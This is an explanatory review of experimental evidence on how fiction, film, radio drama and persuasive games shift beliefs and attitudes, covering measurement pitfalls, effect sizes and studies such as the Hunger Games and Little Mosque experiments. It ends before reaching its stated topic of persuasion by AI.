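# How much stories, games and other media change political and ethical beliefs, and what this implies for persuasion by AI

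## What counts as changing a belief, and how it is measured

Media persuasion is the change in people's beliefs, attitudes or conduct caused by what they watch, read, hear or play. Some of it is deliberate. Development organisations have used feature films to tell people in India about their rights under anti-poverty programmes, and radio dramas to encourage ethnic reconciliation in Rwanda. Much of it is incidental, as when a thriller made only to entertain changes how its audience sees the police. Social scientists have studied media persuasion since at least the 1930s. AI systems can now write stories and argue with people one at a time, and findings about older media offer a baseline for judging how far these systems might change political and ethical views.

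Many people credit books and films with large effects on them, but experiments find more modest effects. The University of Liverpool's *Can reading for pleasure improve your life?* describes a British poll in which 27% said that reading had inspired a positive change in their lives, such as looking for a new job or leaving a bad relationship. A chocolate brand commissioned the poll on behalf of a reading programme. The pollsters questioned 2,000 adults, according to Refinery29's *People Who Do This Regularly Are Happier & More Confident* (2016). *How Influential Is Atlas Shrugged?*, an article on the website Libertarianism.org, describes a 1991 survey of American book-club subscribers in which 778 of 2,032 respondents named at least one book that had influenced their lives. The Bible led with 166 mentions, and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* came next with 17. *The persuasive effects of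 narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of films, television and radio drama and found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 6 points on a typical 0 to 100 scale.

Part of the gap arises because the two kinds of evidence concern different things. A reader might describe a change in their own life, such as leaving a bad marriage after finishing a novel, while participants in an experiment usually answer a few questions about a film's topic. Rahmani and colleagues note that experimenters have found few cases of stories changing people's broad values.

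### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) defines a belief as a judgement about whether a proposition is true. An attitude is how far a person feels for or against something, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their agreement on a scale. An intention is what someone plans to do, and a behaviour is what they actually do.

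A story can change a person's factual beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour without changing the other three. For example, four people might watch a film about a refugee family settling in a small town. The first comes to believe that most refugees find work within a few years, which he had doubted, but still wants the government to admit fewer of them. The second learns no new facts but feels warmer towards refugees and now favours admitting more, though she has no plan to do anything about it. The third, who already gave the most sympathetic answers a questionnaire allowed, decides to help at a language class but never goes. The fourth donates ten pounds at the door because the person in front did, with no change in opinions or plans. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would detect a change in only one of the four viewers.

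Whether statistics or stories appear more persuasive can depend on which outcome is measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies of the same question), found that in health messages statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

In practice, beliefs and attitudes are often hard to separate. In one well-known experiment, readers who were more absorbed in a violent story agreed more that the world is a dangerous place. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) points out that this answer may express passing gloom more than a factual estimate of risk. Similarly, a moral statement such as "It is wrong to turn refugees away" seems to be something a person could believe to be true or false, but surveys mostly record responses to it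 as they do attitudes, by strength of agreement.

### Why researchers do not simply ask people whether they changed

Pollsters often ask people whether a film or programme changed their opinion. Morning Consult's *Democrats, Republicans Mostly Split Over Whether Films, Shows Alter Views on Issues* (2019) reports a survey of 2,200 American adults. Among Democrats who had watched a film or programme about racism, 52% said it had changed their opinion "some" or "a lot", while 71% of Republicans who had watched one said it had changed theirs little or not at all.

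There is good reason to distrust both figures. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock 2021) compared such answers with the results of a randomised experiment. Participants read a profile of Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said that the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said that it made no difference. In the experiment, other participants read the profile with or without the accusation and then rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation moved average support by only 0.02 points among Democrats, but cut it by 2 points among Republicans. The Democrats who answered the direct question had apparently used it to say that they disliked Cornish, and the Republicans to say that they would stand by him.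 Graham and Coppock use the term "response substitution" for this tendency to report a current view when asked how much it has changed. The party split in the film survey looks very much like another case of it.

Memory causes an error in the other direction. Wolfe and Williams recruited 128 American undergraduates with firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The students recorded their views and, 7 to 11 weeks later, read a text arguing one side. Those who read the side they disagreed with moved 1.8 points towards the middle of a nine-point scale. When asked to recall their original answers, they gave ones that implied a shift of less than half a point.

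People can report changes in their beliefs that did not happen and miss ones that did. Testimony about a life-changing novel may still be true, and for a rare, drastic change it may be the only evidence. But schools use exams to test pupils' French, and Currie and colleagues compare relying on such testimony to relying on pupils' assurances that they have learned the language very well.

### Random assignment and control groups

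The standard test in this field is the randomised experiment. Let Y(1) be the answer a person would give to a question about refugees after seeing a film, and Y(0) the answer she would give without seeing it. The effect of the film on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both answers, because she either saw the film or did not. Researchers therefore decide by chance who sees it. With enough people, this makes the two groups alike on average in politics, education, temperament and everything else, so the difference between their average answers estimates the film's average effect, but not how the effect varied from person to person.

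Comparing people who chose to watch a film with people who did not cannot reliably show whether the film changed beliefs. In the Morning Consult survey, 79% of Democrats had seen a programme about racism, against 65% of Republicans, so viewers and non-viewers would have differed in their opinions even before the viewers watched.

Comparing the same people's answers before and after reading a text can overstate the text's effect, as the spanking study shows. Students who read a text they already agreed with also moved towards the middle, by 0.4 points. The text supported their view, so it probably didn't cause the shift. A likelier cause is that Wolfe and Williams had selected students with extreme answers, and people selected this way tend to give milder answers the next time, whatever happens in between. Subtracting the 0.4 points from the 1.8 leaves about 1.4 points as the effect of reading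 an opposing text rather than a supporting one.

The meaning of a study's result depends on what the control group (the comparison group) receives. If the control group receives nothing, the difference between it and the film's viewers reflects everything about the experience, including the plot, the facts in the film, and the effect of spending an hour on something. If the control group watches an unrelated film as a placebo, the difference no longer includes the effect of simply watching a film. In both cases, a positive result means that the film persuades, but not necessarily because of its story, since a two-page leaflet with the same facts might have worked as well. To test whether the story matters, researchers give the control group the same information without the story.

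Experiments of this last kind are scarce. Rahmani and colleagues found 63 comparisons against no message or an unrelated one, but only 14 against equivalent information. Such experiments are also easy to get wrong. If one group watches a drama and the other reads a fact sheet, the groups differ in medium as well as form. Rahmani and colleagues excluded studies with this flaw.

### Effect sizes

Studies use different scales, so researchers who combine their results convert them to a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.5 SD means that the gap between the average answers of the treated and control groups is half that spread.

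Some researchers report a correlation, r, instead. In an experiment this is the correlation between having received the story (scored 1 for yes and 0 for no) and the answer given afterwards. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 results from 7,376 participants and reported r = 0.17 for beliefs. When the two groups are of equal size, the conversion is

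d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Here 2r is 0.34. The square of 0.17 is 0.029, and the square root of 1 − 0.029 is 0.985. Dividing 0.34 by 0.985 gives about 0.35 SD. On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have an SD of 25, that is 0.35 × 25, or about 9 points.

The same result can sound trivial or impressive depending on how it is expressed. Squaring r shows that exposure to the story accounted for only 3% of the variation in people's answers. But if answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 SD moves the average person from the middle of the control group to a position above 64% of it. A 9-point shift can also move more or fewer than 9 people in a hundred across the midpoint of the scale, depending on where opinion started. If opinion centred on 50 and everyone moved up by 9 points, about 14 people in a hundred would cross the midpoint. Fewer would cross if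 opinion had started far from it.

The shift in points also depends on how widely answers are spread. On a question where people nearly agree and the SD is only 10, an effect of 0.35 SD amounts to 3.5 points. The figure of 0.17 is also only one estimate. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found r = 0.063, which the formula converts to 0.13 SD, or about 3 points with the larger SD used earlier.

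### Demand effects, publication bias and forced exposure

People who answer a questionnaire about refugees just after watching a film about refugees can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. Psychologists call these demand effects. Showing the control group an unrelated film, such as a cookery programme, does not remove them, because that group gets no such hint. Asking the questions weeks later, in a survey with no visible link to the film, helps a good deal. It also addresses Currie and colleagues' worry that tests given straight after reading may measure a mood.

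Publication bias arises when journals publish striking results but not null ones. A small study is noisy, so it reaches statistical significance only when its estimate is large. If journals accept only significant results, published effects will therefore tend to be larger in smaller studies. Rahmani and colleagues, who also searched for unpublished dissertations, found almost no sign of this pattern across 377 findings. That is reassuring, but another of their choices could push the average up. When the original researchers had made no clear prediction about the direction of an effect, Rahmani and colleagues recorded its size without its sign, so even a film with no effect would contribute a small positive number by chance.

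The third difficulty is forced exposure. Participants watch a film to the end because a researcher has asked or paid them to, when at home they might have chosen something else. Such an experiment estimates the film's effect on people who sit through it, including many who otherwise never would have, and provides little evidence about who would choose to watch.

### Reach, movement and retention

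A message's effect on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches, how far it moves them, and how much of that movement lasts. The lasting effect is roughly the product of the three. For example, a hypothetical film that reaches 10% of adults and moves them by 9 points, a third of which remains after six months, would change the population average by 0.10 × 9 × ⅓, or 0.3 points. A hypothetical soap opera that moves its viewers by only 2 points, but reaches 60% of adults and keeps half of its effect, would change the average by 0.6 points. The size of an effect in the laboratory is therefore not enough to predict the effect on a country.

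Most experiments measure only a story's immediate effect, not how many people it reaches or how much of the effect lasts. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be their reach, because people who would avoid a lecture on refugees may happily watch a drama about them. They could not test this because none of the experiments they collected both compared a story with a plain message and let people decline to watch. There is also little evidence on retention, the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. In more than half of the studies, researchers measured the effect only once, straight after the story ended.

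## Experiments with fiction, film and radio drama

Psychologists have several explanations for how a story might change what people think or do. They lead to different predictions about who will change, in which direction, and for how long.

### Theories of how stories persuade

The best-known explanation for how stories change beliefs is transportation, which means being so absorbed in a story that you pay more attention to it than to your surroundings. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published a scale for measuring it in 2000. People who read a story they used about a dangerous psychiatric patient came to hold more negative beliefs about psychiatric patients. *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) cites this result alongside experiments in which readers came to believe claims that had little to do with the plot. If transportation causes the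 change, more absorbed readers should change their beliefs more, and distracting readers should weaken the effect. A correlation between absorption and agreement is weak evidence for this, because someone who already fears psychiatric patients may find a story about a dangerous one more gripping.

Another explanation, which Michael Slater and Donna Rouner set out in 2002, is that stories persuade people by giving them less reason to argue back. People who notice that a leaflet is meant to change their minds tend to argue with it in their heads. A voter who wants fewer refugees admitted might read that most refugees find work and think of some who did not. The same voter watching a drama about refugees is busy following the plot and may not notice that there is anything to argue with. The theory implies that a story's advantage over a leaflet should be largest among people who disagree with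 the message, and should shrink if they are told beforehand that the writers wanted to persuade them.

Viewers may also identify with a character, temporarily taking on the character's point of view and sharing their experiences. The direction of any change in viewers' beliefs should then depend on which character they identify with, which writers do not fully control. The American sitcom *All in the Family* made fun of a bigot called Archie Bunker, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Writing a New Story*, some viewers identified with him and saw nothing wrong with his racial and ethnic slurs.

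The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people learn by imitating others, including fictional characters, especially those they see doing well. If he is right, fiction should change what viewers do, how confident they are that they can do it, and what they think other people regard as normal.

All of these processes could operate in the same film. People may also simply learn from the information in a story, much as they would from a leaflet.

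### Dystopian fiction and political violence

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on whether dystopian fiction makes people more willing to accept political violence. The experiments drew mainly on *The Hunger Games*, a series of novels and films about a country whose rulers force children to fight to the death on television.

In the first experiment, 272 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were randomly assigned to three groups. One group read about 1,700 words from the opening of the first novel and watched 18 minutes of film clips, in which the heroine takes her sister's place in the contest, fights alongside rebels and inspires people to bomb a government dam. Another group read and watched similar material from *Divergent*, a series about a society divided into rigid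 factions. The control group answered the questions before seeing any of this material.

Participants rated how justifiable various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a slider from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 in the control group, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*. The averages for violent protest were 12, 20 and 18. Ratings of civil disobedience, which averaged 68 in the control group, did not differ reliably between groups.

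The second experiment, with 408 students from 28 colleges, tested whether any violent film would have the same effect. A comparison group watched car crashes and fistfights from the *Fast and Furious* films. Jones and Paris report on the website Good Authority that these clips did not significantly raise support for violence, while *The Hunger Games* again did. But the comparison was uneven, because the *Fast and Furious* clips lasted less than six minutes and viewers found them much less upsetting and inspiring.

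The third experiment, with 293 students, compared *The Hunger Games* with news reports and footage of the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. Students who had seen the fiction were more willing to justify violence than students who had seen the news, and Jones and Paris concluded that fiction is sometimes more powerful than real events. The full results support a more cautious reading. The average rating for armed rebellion was 29 after the fiction, 23 after the news and 24 among students who had seen neither. The 5-point difference between the fiction and no media was not statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance because they count only a change in the predicted direction as evidence.

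The injustice was also less clear in the Thai protests. Thailand's government had won an election, and the opposition was strongest among the urban middle class and elites, so a student could reasonably think rebellion less justified there than against fictional rulers who make children kill each other. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of fiction from the effect of a clearer injustice.

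Across all three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 after *The Hunger Games* and 20 in the control groups. Few participants seem to have been trying to please the researchers. When Jones and Paris asked what the study was for, 2 of 973 people guessed a hypothesis, and another 52 came close.

The meaning of the 7 points is less clear. The average stayed near the "never justifiable" end of the scale, and nobody asked the participants again later. People who have just watched children die in an arena may also think of the fictional government when a question mentions an unjust one, and so answer differently without changing their view of any real government. People who already knew *The Hunger Games* seem to have moved at least as much as newcomers, although the estimate is imprecise. If the story worked by teaching people something new, it should have had less effect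 on those who already knew it, so this result fits better with the story acting as a reminder.

Jones and Paris found no increase in support for women as leaders or soldiers, though imitation theory might predict one because the heroine of *The Hunger Games* leads and fights. In the third experiment, support for women's equal access to combat roles was 9 points lower among those who had seen the fiction than in the control group. Support was already high, so it had limited room to rise. Jones and Paris also found no sign that dark stories reduce trust in politicians, although many commentators expect them to.

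### A sitcom and prejudice against Muslims

Murrar and Brauer (2018), in *Entertainment-education effectively reduces prejudice*, used a longer exposure and retested participants weeks later. They recruited 193 White people in the American Midwest, of whom 135 were psychology students and 58 had answered advertisements in places such as grocery stores. They randomly assigned each participant to watch six episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom about Muslims in a small Canadian town, or *Friends*, whose main characters are all White. The writers of *Little Mosque* wanted to increase understanding of Western Muslims and gave the characters ordinary troubles, such as disagreements with parents and awkward romances.

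Murrar and Brauer then measured prejudice both explicitly and implicitly, the latter with tests that try to detect it without asking about it. Pacific Standard's *How Hollywood Can Help Reduce Prejudice* mentions a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards Muslims. Those who had watched *Little Mosque* showed less prejudice on both kinds of measure, and still did when tested again four to six weeks later. A fifth of the participants did not return for the second test, but their earlier scores were similar to those of the people who did, so their absence probably does not explain the result.

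The second test is the most valuable part of the experiment, because a passing mood or a wish to please the researchers is less likely to explain a difference a month later. But 193 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference. Murrar and Brauer calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.40 SD or larger. An experiment this small is likely to overestimate any effect it finds.

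In a second experiment, Murrar and Brauer compared a four-minute music video featuring likeable Muslims with two established ways of reducing prejudice: imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of the group, and reading an article arguing that groups can change. Only the video reduced prejudice. *Entertainment Education as a Means to Reduce Anti-Muslim Prejudice* describes a replication with 203 people in Germany, in which the video again did better than both alternatives and a control condition.

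In the American experiments, participants who identified more with Muslims showed less prejudice, as identification theory would suggest. The German replication supports the effect, but identification did not account for it there. The video seemed to work by making people less anxious about contact with Muslims and more inclined to think that groups can change. Neither pattern is strong evidence of why the video worked, because the researchers randomised who watched it but not the feelings it produced. People who dislike Muslims less for any reason will probably also report identifying with them more. Music videos also have little plot, so this one may have reduced prejudice more by showing friendly people than by telling a story.

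### The largest meta-analysis

The meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues includes the experiments on dystopian fiction and on anti-Muslim prejudice, along with many less political ones. One team tested whether an episode of *The X-Files* encourages belief in conspiracies, another tested whether *The Cider House Rules* changes views on abortion, and many others tested whether a drama persuades people to attend a cancer screening.

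Rahmani and colleagues searched for randomised experiments published from 2009 to 2020 that used films, television, radio drama or podcasts. They narrowed 8,920 articles to 57, which included 77 comparisons and 377 findings from 24,380 people. They gave more weight to more precise findings. Of the 57 articles, 42 reported research in the United States.

The main analysis covers the 63 comparisons in which the control group received no message or an unrelated one. The overall effect was 0.236 SD. The table gives this effect and those for the main subgroups, with 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the range of true averages compatible with the data.

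| | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 |
| Beliefs | 0.316 | 0.082 to 0.550 |
| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.114 to 0.484 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.149 to 0.404 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.008 to 0.411 |
| Importance given to an issue | 0.163 | −0.129 to 0.455 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.058 | −0.185 to 0.301 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 |
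| Online experiments | 0.276 | −0.018 to 0.570 |
| Field experiments | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 |
| Measured immediately | 0.268 | 0.168 to 0.368 |
| Measured after a delay | 0.199 | 0.033 to 0.364 |

The effect on behaviour is the least certain of the four main outcomes because its interval almost reaches zero. The figure for norms fits poorly with the theory that stories work by changing people's sense of what is normal, though it comes from only eight studies.

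The gap between laboratory and field results matters most for judging how much stories influence people in ordinary life. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25, the average effect is about 8 points in the laboratory and about 3 in the field, and the interval for the field average includes zero. One likely reason is that people watch less attentively in the field. A student in a laboratory does little but watch the film, while a villager at an outdoor screening may talk to friends or leave early. The experiments also differ in their topics, countries and delays, so the setting need not explain the whole gap. But Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like conditions than in the field, which suggests that the setting explains some of it.

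Stories made purely to entertain had about the same average effect (0.241) as stories made to educate or persuade (0.233). These averages are not directly comparable, because researchers mostly tested entertainment in laboratories and educational drama in the field, and the topics hardly overlapped. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other outcomes, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

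The average may also overstate how far a film would move opinion on political questions such as taxation or abortion. Of the 63 comparisons, 28 concern health and 22 concern stigma or prejudice. Most viewers have already heard the arguments about taxation and abortion, but people rarely have a settled ideological position on a topic like cervical screening.

### How far to trust the average

Rahmani and colleagues published in October 2025, but their search stopped in 2020, so the average leaves out five years of research. Because they did not register their plan in advance, readers also cannot tell which decisions they made before seeing the data, such as how to separate immediate from delayed measurement.

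A more specific concern is that when findings had no clear predicted direction, Rahmani and colleagues recorded their size and dropped the sign. Suppose that a film has no effect and a researcher tests it on two groups of 50 people. Chance differences between the groups would scatter the results around zero with a standard error of about √(2/50), or 0.2 SD. Over many repetitions, the positive and negative results would average zero. Without their signs, they would average about 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 SD, which is two thirds of the overall effect that Rahmani and colleagues report.

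The rule probably distorts the real average much less. It applied only where theory gave no clear direction, and it inflates the results of small, noisy experiments more than those of large ones. If it had affected many findings, smaller experiments should show larger effects, but Rahmani and colleagues found essentially no relationship between an experiment's size and its effect.

The comparison over time is the least reliable part. The short-term and delayed figures, 0.268 and 0.199, come mostly from different experiments, so their ratio is weak evidence that about three quarters of an effect lasts. Researchers almost never followed up online experiments, so the delayed figure draws more heavily on laboratory and field experiments. Field experiments tend to find smaller effects at any time, which would exaggerate the decline. But researchers may be more likely to follow up a drama that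 people heard for months than a ten-minute clip, which would make the decline look smaller. The delays also ranged from a week to two years. Experiments that measured both short-term and long-term effects are a better guide, and Rahmani and colleagues report that almost all of them show the effect shrinking.

### Why other meta-analyses give different figures

Braddock and Dillard found larger effects. Their correlations were 0.17 for beliefs and intentions, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, which convert to between 0.35 and 0.47 SD. The figure for behaviour is the least certain, since it comes from five studies with fewer than 1,000 people in total. They also compared stories with control conditions, and their figures for beliefs, attitudes and intentions are not far above the 0.322 that Rahmani and colleagues found in laboratories. Much of the difference between the two teams'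 results may come from the field experiments, many of them recent, which made up 44% of Rahmani and colleagues' findings and lowered their average.

At the other extreme, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* gives a figure that converts to only 0.13 SD. According to Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, this is the advantage of health stories over health messages without a story. The comparison group had also received a persuasive message, so the total effect of the stories could be larger. The advantage was significant for audio and video but not for print. It appeared in messages about preventing or detecting illness, but not in those urging people to give up a habit.

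The measured effect depends partly on what the control group receives. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 studies of health messages in popular media, from a search that ran to January 2024. The average effect was 0.60 SD when the control group was passive, for example because it received nothing, and 0.19 SD when it was active, for example because it received plain information.

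| Meta-analysis | What the story competed with | Topics | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doré and colleagues | Passive control | Health | 0.60 |
| Braddock and Dillard | Control condition | Mixed | 0.35 to 0.47, by outcome |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | Mixed | 0.24 |
| Doré and colleagues | Active control | Health | 0.19 |
| Oschatz and Marker | Message without a story | Mostly health | 0.14 |
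| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | Message without a story | Health | 0.13 |

The averages can also depend on a single study. Doré and colleagues report an overall effect of 0.28 SD after excluding one experiment that a statistical test had flagged as an outlier. With it included, the effect falls to 0.15 SD and is no longer statistically significant. In that experiment, as Rahmani and colleagues describe it, 627 people either watched clips from *Contagion*, a thriller about a pandemic, or received plain information about influenza, and the plain information did much better. Unlike Rahmani and colleagues, Doré and colleagues found statistical signs of publication bias. They had not searched for unpublished work.

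### Stories against plain information

The theories of transportation and reduced counter-arguing both imply that a story should persuade better than the same facts presented plainly. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons that test this. On average, the stories were more persuasive by 0.231 SD, but the confidence interval runs from −0.133 to 0.595, so the true advantage could be large, zero or slightly negative. The estimate for attitudes alone is 0.444, but its interval, from −0.541 to 1.429, is too wide to be of much use. The estimate for beliefs is 0.008.

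The overall figure also looks odd beside the main result. The effect of stories was 0.231 compared with plain information and 0.236 compared with nothing. Taken literally, this would mean that plain information has almost no effect. More likely, the two sets of experiments differ and the smaller set is too noisy to compare with the larger one.

Oschatz and Marker provide a more precise estimate by pooling 14 experiments in which people read, heard or watched either one story or one message without a story, and answered questions both immediately and later. The immediate advantage of stories was 0.14 SD (interval 0.048 to 0.239), or 3 or 4 points on the same 0 to 100 scale. The advantage was 0.17 SD for attitudes and 0.16 SD for intentions, but for beliefs it was only 0.02 SD and not significant.

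Even this estimate may not isolate the effect of the story form, because Oschatz and Marker did not require the two messages to contain the same information. A patient's account of cancer treatment, for example, can differ from a hospital brochure in many ways besides having a plot. All but two of the experiments were about health. The estimated advantage over plain messages was slightly smaller for made-up stories (0.07 SD immediately and 0.08 later, neither significant) than for true ones (0.09 and 0.11).

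Oschatz and Marker also tested whether transportation explains the advantage. Stories absorbed people more than plain messages did, and greater absorption went with slightly more persuasion. But absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of a total advantage of roughly 0.14, and in the later measurements its contribution was indistinguishable from zero. Few of the experiments had measured transportation, so the test could easily have missed a modest role, but it offers little support for the idea that absorption is the main reason stories persuade.

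However, the meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics influenced both beliefs and attitudes more than stories did. It suggests that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, which statistics encourage, while intentions depend more on feeling, which stories encourage. Oschatz and Marker's results agree about intentions but not about attitudes, perhaps because the stories were compared with different kinds of message. A good statistic is a strong argument, so a story could be less persuasive than a statistic but more persuasive than an ordinary brochure. Doré and colleagues did not find this split between attitudes and intentions, with effects of 0.18 SD on attitudes and 0.17 SD on intentions.

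Observational evidence from an online forum suggests that stories help persuade people. On ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, used a language model to score how story-like each of 963,253 comments was. The odds of a delta were 57% higher for a comment that scored one standard deviation above another of the same length. About 11 comments in a thousand earn a delta, and an increase of that size would raise the rate to roughly 17 or 18. Stories may not be the cause, because people with relevant experience may both tell more stories and know more about the subject. Two earlier analyses of the forum found little or no link between stories and persuasion.

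Present evidence suggests that people who give their full attention to a story end up with much the same factual beliefs as people who give it to a plain message, though the story may shift their attitudes slightly more. These experiments did not test how well each format attracts attention, but Rahmani and colleagues note that participants consistently enjoyed stories more. For example, women found a drama about cervical cancer more interesting than an instructional film on the same subject.

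### Whether the effects fade or grow

The effects of most persuasion fade, but some researchers have suggested that those of fiction grow with time. The idea comes from the "sleeper effect", which Carl Hovland and colleagues described in 1949. The usual explanation is that people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source and remember the message. Fiction could plausibly produce this effect, since readers know that the author made it up but may later forget where they read a claim.

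Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative sleeper effects. In an absolute sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time. In a relative one, a trusted source loses its advantage over a distrusted source, but neither message gains influence. Only an absolute effect would mean that a novel changes its readers more two weeks after they finish it than on the day they finish.

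For *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or a control story. Those who read the first story became more inclined to believe its false claims, and the effect was larger in a group that answered two weeks later than in a group that answered at once. They were less certain of their beliefs straight after the story, but their certainty had returned to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter concluded that these readers had absorbed the claims into their general knowledge.

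The experiment had only 81 participants. If Appel and Richter divided them evenly by story and by delay, each group had about 20 people, and differences between groups this small can easily arise by chance. *Our House of Cards*, a conference paper on fiction and political beliefs, cites a 2011 study by Jensen and colleagues as further evidence that fiction's effect on beliefs grows over time.

Larger bodies of evidence do not show that the effects of stories generally grow over time. Oschatz and Marker set out three possibilities. The effects of stories and plain messages might fade together as newer messages displace both. The effects of stories might fade faster, because people absorbed in a plot do not think hard about the arguments, and hard thinking makes a change last. Or they might fade more slowly, because people go on thinking about the characters. The advantage of stories was 0.14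 SD immediately and 0.16 SD after delays that averaged two months, so it did not change significantly. Oschatz and Marker took this as support for the first possibility. Their comparison cannot show how fast the effects fade, because it measures only the gap between the two kinds of message.

One of their results suggests that the advantage of stories may shrink as the delay grows, though they describe the slope, −0.002, as close to zero. They recorded delays in days, and if the slope is also per day, the advantage would shrink by about 0.12 SD in two months, which is most of it. But this slope comes from comparing different experiments, so it is no more reliable than the other comparisons of that kind.

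Doré and colleagues found a smaller average effect at follow-up (0.23 SD) than immediately afterwards (0.32 SD), though the two averages again come from partly different studies. Rahmani and colleagues also saw a decline in almost every experiment with both early and late measurements, so it is safer to assume that effects on attitudes fade. Appel and Richter's result may be an exception because their readers picked up incidental facts that nobody was likely to dispute in the following fortnight, whereas a viewer whose opinion on immigration has shifted goes back to the same friends, newspapers and arguments as before.

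## Experiments with persuasive games

A persuasive game is designed to change what players think or do about a real issue. Designers have made them about poverty, diet, forced labour, refugees and the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, and many are free to play online. Unlike film viewers, players make decisions and see what happens. This might make games more persuasive than films, because players work out the message for themselves, or less persuasive, because they can work out a different message from the one the designer intended.

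### How rules can make an argument

The best-known theory of how games persuade comes from the designer and scholar Ian Bogost, whose book *Persuasive Games* appeared in 2007. Bogost calls persuasion through rules "procedural rhetoric". For example, a designer who thinks that fast-food companies are corrupt can make a game in which players run one and discover that honest management fails, whereas a writer would describe the companies' corrupt acts.

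In *McDonald's Videogame*, which the designer Paolo Pedercini released in 2006 under the name Molleindustria, the player runs every stage of a burger business. They raise cattle and grow soy in South America, and on a factory farm they feed cows, inject them with hormones and control disease. They also hire and manage restaurant staff, and set advertising and company policy at head office. Costs soon rise above revenue. The player can then clear rainforest for more cropland, mix waste into the cattle feed, fire troublesome workers and corrupt officials to limit the public outcry. A player who refuses cannot keep the company profitable. The rules therefore amount to a claim that a global fast-food company needs corruption to survive, although no character states it.

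The strength of the game's argument depends on how accurately it models the industry. Pedercini chose the costs and revenues, so a player who goes bankrupt learns what Pedercini believes about the industry, and a sceptic can reasonably reply that the numbers are made up.

Players can also accept the model and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a chapter of *Persuasive Gaming in Context*, edited by de la Hera, Jansz and colleagues (2021), Bogost reports that many players, including some of Bogost's students, came away feeling sorry for McDonald's executives because the job was so hard. This is a fair reading of the rules, since executives seem less to blame if the system forces whoever runs the company to behave badly. Another games scholar, Miguel Sicart, had made a broader objection in 2011. He argued that a designer cannot fix a game's meaning in advance through the rules, because players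 make their own decisions and have their own experience of the game.

Bogost's chapter is much more sceptical than the 2007 book. Before the 2004 American election, Bogost predicted that by 2008 every candidate for major office would have a PlayStation-quality game setting out their policies. Candidates turned to YouTube and Facebook instead, and Bogost writes that the prediction could not have been more wrong. Bogost's *Fatworld*, an elaborate simulation of how income, farm subsidies and health care affect what people eat, did badly. Around the same time, a simple website on which children dragged foods onto a plate won a White House contest and became a great success. Bogost came to think that persuasive games worked mainly through publicity. Journalists liked the idea of a game about poverty or school funding, and far more people thought about playing such games than played them.

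These doubts are mostly about reach. Experiments cannot settle them, but they can measure how far a game moves the people who play it.

### The average effect

For a long time designers rarely tested their persuasive games. *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition* (Soekarjo and van Oostendorp, 2015) reports a search that found 60 such games. For 45 of them, nobody had published results on whether they worked. Researchers had tested the other 15, but measured attitudes for only six. Most of those six studies found more favourable attitudes after play than before, which is weak evidence without a control group. Eight of the 15 studies had a control group, and in seven of those eight it received no information.

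Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023), in *Video Games and Attitude Change*, pooled a larger set of studies of games with a story. They report results as Hedges' g, which is the effect in standard deviations, slightly corrected for small samples. The average effect was 0.24 across 101 results for explicit attitudes, which people report in questionnaires, and 0.36 across 18 results for implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from indirect tests.

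The figure for explicit attitudes is almost the same as the overall average that Rahmani and colleagues found for film, television and radio drama. The two sets of studies cover different topics and use different control groups, so the match may be partly coincidence. But if interactivity made games several times as persuasive as films, the two averages should differ clearly.

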